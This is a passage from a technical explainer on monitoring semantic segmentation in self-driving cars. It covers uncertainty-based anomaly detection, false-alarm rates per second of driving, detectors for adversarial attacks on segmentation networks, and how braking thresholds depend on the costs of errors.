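The same signal can reveal a missed lorry. In the earlier example where both lorry pixels were labelled road, their winning sums were only 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.81 on the real road. The error wasn't visible in the label map, but a threshold of 0.5 on the winning sum would have flagged both pixels.

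The Eindhoven University of Technology team that won the 2024 BRAVO challenge tried both kinds of decoder on the largest DINOv2 encoder. All scores are percentages.

| Decoder | mIoU | Wrong pixels accepted along with 95% of correct ones | Known pixels flagged when catching 95% of unknown ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer (pixelwise) | 77.6 | 37.6 | 15.3 |
| Mask2Former | 78.2 | 63.6 | 4.5 |

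Mask2Former was much better at finding unknown objects but much worse at finding its own mistakes among known classes. The team used its confidence values without adjustment, so adjusting them may partly correct this weakness. If a pixel's highest summed class score is low, that is a good sign that no known region covers it, but a query that confidently misclassifies a bus as a truck still produces a high score.

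BRAVO's index is the harmonic mean of two scores, so a low score on either lowers the index considerably. The first score measures accuracy and confidence on known classes, and the second measures detection of unknown objects. The winning entry, a smaller DINOv2 encoder with a linear layer, scored 69.8 on the first and 88.1 on the second, for an index of 77.9. The Mask2Former version scored 49.7 and 92.1, for an index of 64.5. Across nearly 100 submissions, Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. Entries trained on several datasets did no better than those trained on Cityscapes alone.

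Pretraining mattered more. With the smallest encoder, the most realistic size for a car, a version pretrained with DINOv2 flagged 20.2 per cent of known pixels as unknown when catching 95 per cent of the unknown ones, compared with 38.6 per cent for a version pretrained only on ImageNet.

By 2026, mask-based methods had greatly reduced the false-alarm rate on the anomaly track. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 2.89 per cent, about the same as Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no retraining. The newer method adds spatial filtering and the CLIP encoder, which helps mostly with small obstacles. Its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found reached 75.0 per cent, the highest in the paper's comparison, when it also received text prompts for unknown objects.

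These benchmarks still cover few difficult conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a new test set because the established ones lack varied weather and complex traffic scenes. Chan and colleagues collected 85 additional images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because these images differed too much from the training images. A monitor that flags anything unfamiliar may flag snow as well as obstacles.

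### What the false-alarm rate means at ten images a second

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.89 per cent, the monitor would wrongly flag around 60,000 of the 2.1 million or so pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image, enough to cover sixty pedestrians of 20 by 50 pixels. At ten images a second, it would wrongly flag about 600,000 pixels every second.

The best obstacle result of 2021 was a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent, measured only on the road, which filled about 39 per cent of the test images. At that rate, about 6,500 pixels per image are wrongly flagged as obstacles, or 65,000 a second at ten images a second. Only about a quarter of the flagged pixels would have belonged to an obstacle, even though obstacles were far more common in this test than on real roads.

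Counting regions shows better what the planning software would receive. With a threshold chosen to balance missed and false pixels, and after removing regions under 50 pixels, maximised entropy produced 151 false regions in 327 images. At ten images a second, that is four to five false obstacles per second. It also missed 136 of the 388 real obstacles, even though covering just over a quarter of an obstacle counted as finding it. Lowering the threshold would find more obstacles but also produce more false alarms.

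### Detecting attacks

An attack can replace the label map with a confident and plausible one, so checking for low confidence may not reveal it. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, detect attacks by segmenting two randomly placed, overlapping crops separately and comparing the labels where they overlap. The labels mostly agree on a clean image but often disagree on an attacked one, because the attacker computes the perturbation for the whole image and cropping removes some of the context it depends on.

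The tested attacks made the network output a picture of Hello Kitty or the same class for every pixel. With five or more pairs of crops, the detector's AUROC was close to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

Xiao and colleagues then tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and optimised the perturbation for the whole image and a set of random crops at once. The detector's AUROC stayed close to 1.00, probably because the attacker could not predict which random crops it would use. In several of the same tests, the AUROC of a simpler detector, which compared the labels before and after blurring the image, fell to zero. Xiao and colleagues found 50 pairs of crops sufficient against informed attackers. Segmenting these crops at 512 × 512 pixels each takes about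 as much computing as segmenting twelve full Cityscapes images.

The crop check works poorly when an attack changes only part of the label map. Nakka and Salzmann tested it on their indirect attacks, which change one part of the image to mislabel objects elsewhere, and on patches at a fixed position. Its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.71 because most of the overlapping regions looked normal.

Their own detector examines the network's internal features instead. For each class, it stores the average feature values μ_c from training images, together with a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary. For a feature vector x at one position, it computes

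d² = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Thequantity d² is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of normal variation. If a single feature averages 10 for road and typically varies by 2, a value of 16 is three units away, so d² is 9. A logistic regression combines the distances from all layers to estimate whether an attack has changed the label at a given position. The detector can therefore locate a mislabelled pedestrian even when the attacker changed only a nearby wall.

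The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for whole images across four networks and four kinds of attack, and from 0.67 to 0.98 for single pixels. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew of the detector. Such an attacker could add the distance to the attack's loss and search for a perturbation that keeps the distance small.

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, detect attacks using only the network's output. They average the entropy and two other uncertainty measures over the image and also compute the mean probability of each class, which gives 22 numbers on Cityscapes. A logistic regression then classifies the image as clean or attacked. They trained it on one weak attack and tested it on others, since a real attacker would probably use an unfamiliar method.

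The detector was right for up to 96.9 per cent of images when the attack hid pedestrians from DeepLabV3+, which is surprisingly good because that attack leaves most labels unchanged. It did less well against strong untargeted attacks, which made the network assign a few classes to large areas with high confidence. A follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, tested more attacks on five networks and found an average detection accuracy of 89.4 per cent. Detection was weaker on the two transformers, where the attacks also changed fewer labels. Both studies chose the best threshold after seeing the results, so accuracy would probably be lower with a threshold fixed in advance. Both also assume that the attacker does not know the detector or does not attack it.

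| Detector | Reported detection | Tested against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | AUROC near 1.00 for attacks on the whole label map, 0.50–0.71 for local ones | yes, but only for attacks on the whole label map |
| Nakka and Salzmann | AUROC 0.87–1.00 per image, 0.67–0.98 per pixel | not in the main experiments |
| Maag and Fischer | up to 96.9% of images for hidden pedestrians | no |
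| *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* | 89.4% of images on average | no |

Results for object detectors suggest that it is important to test defences against informed attackers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attackers who adapted their patches could bypass many defences. Defences with complex or random components held up better, which fits the success of random crops. *SpaNN* (2025), a patch detector for convolutional networks, was designed to counter attackers who try to remain undetected, and its evaluation includes such an attacker.

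### What the car does on an alarm

An alarm about one region gives the planning software more options than an alarm about the whole image. The software can treat a suspicious region as an obstacle, whatever its label, or ignore it if it lies outside the car's path. If a detector flags only the whole image, the alarm doesn't show which labels may be wrong, so the car has to rely on other sensors, slow down, hand control to a driver or stop.

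The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that an obstacle is really there, braking is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of braking for nothing and M the cost of missing the obstacle. If a miss is a thousand times as costly, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1 per cent. The estimate therefore has to be well calibrated at very low probabilities, which the usual ECE hardly measures. Slowing down gently costs less than emergency braking, so it can have a lower threshold and give the car time to collect more images.

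Even a low false-alarm rate makes it impractical to brake hard at every alarm. A monitor that checks ten images a second, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per image, would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Passengers would not tolerate so many sudden stops, which could also cause rear-end collisions.

Requiring several alarms in a row removes brief errors. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, waiting for three consecutive alarms would reduce false alarms from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours. The wait takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. However, a shadow or an unusual road surface can trigger the same false alarm in image after image, so the reduction would be smaller in practice. Measuring it would require long recordings of ordinary driving, because benchmarks of single images are not a substitute.

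A car that stops on every persistent alarm would also be easier to attack. A poster could stop traffic just by triggering the monitor, even if it changed none of the network's labels.
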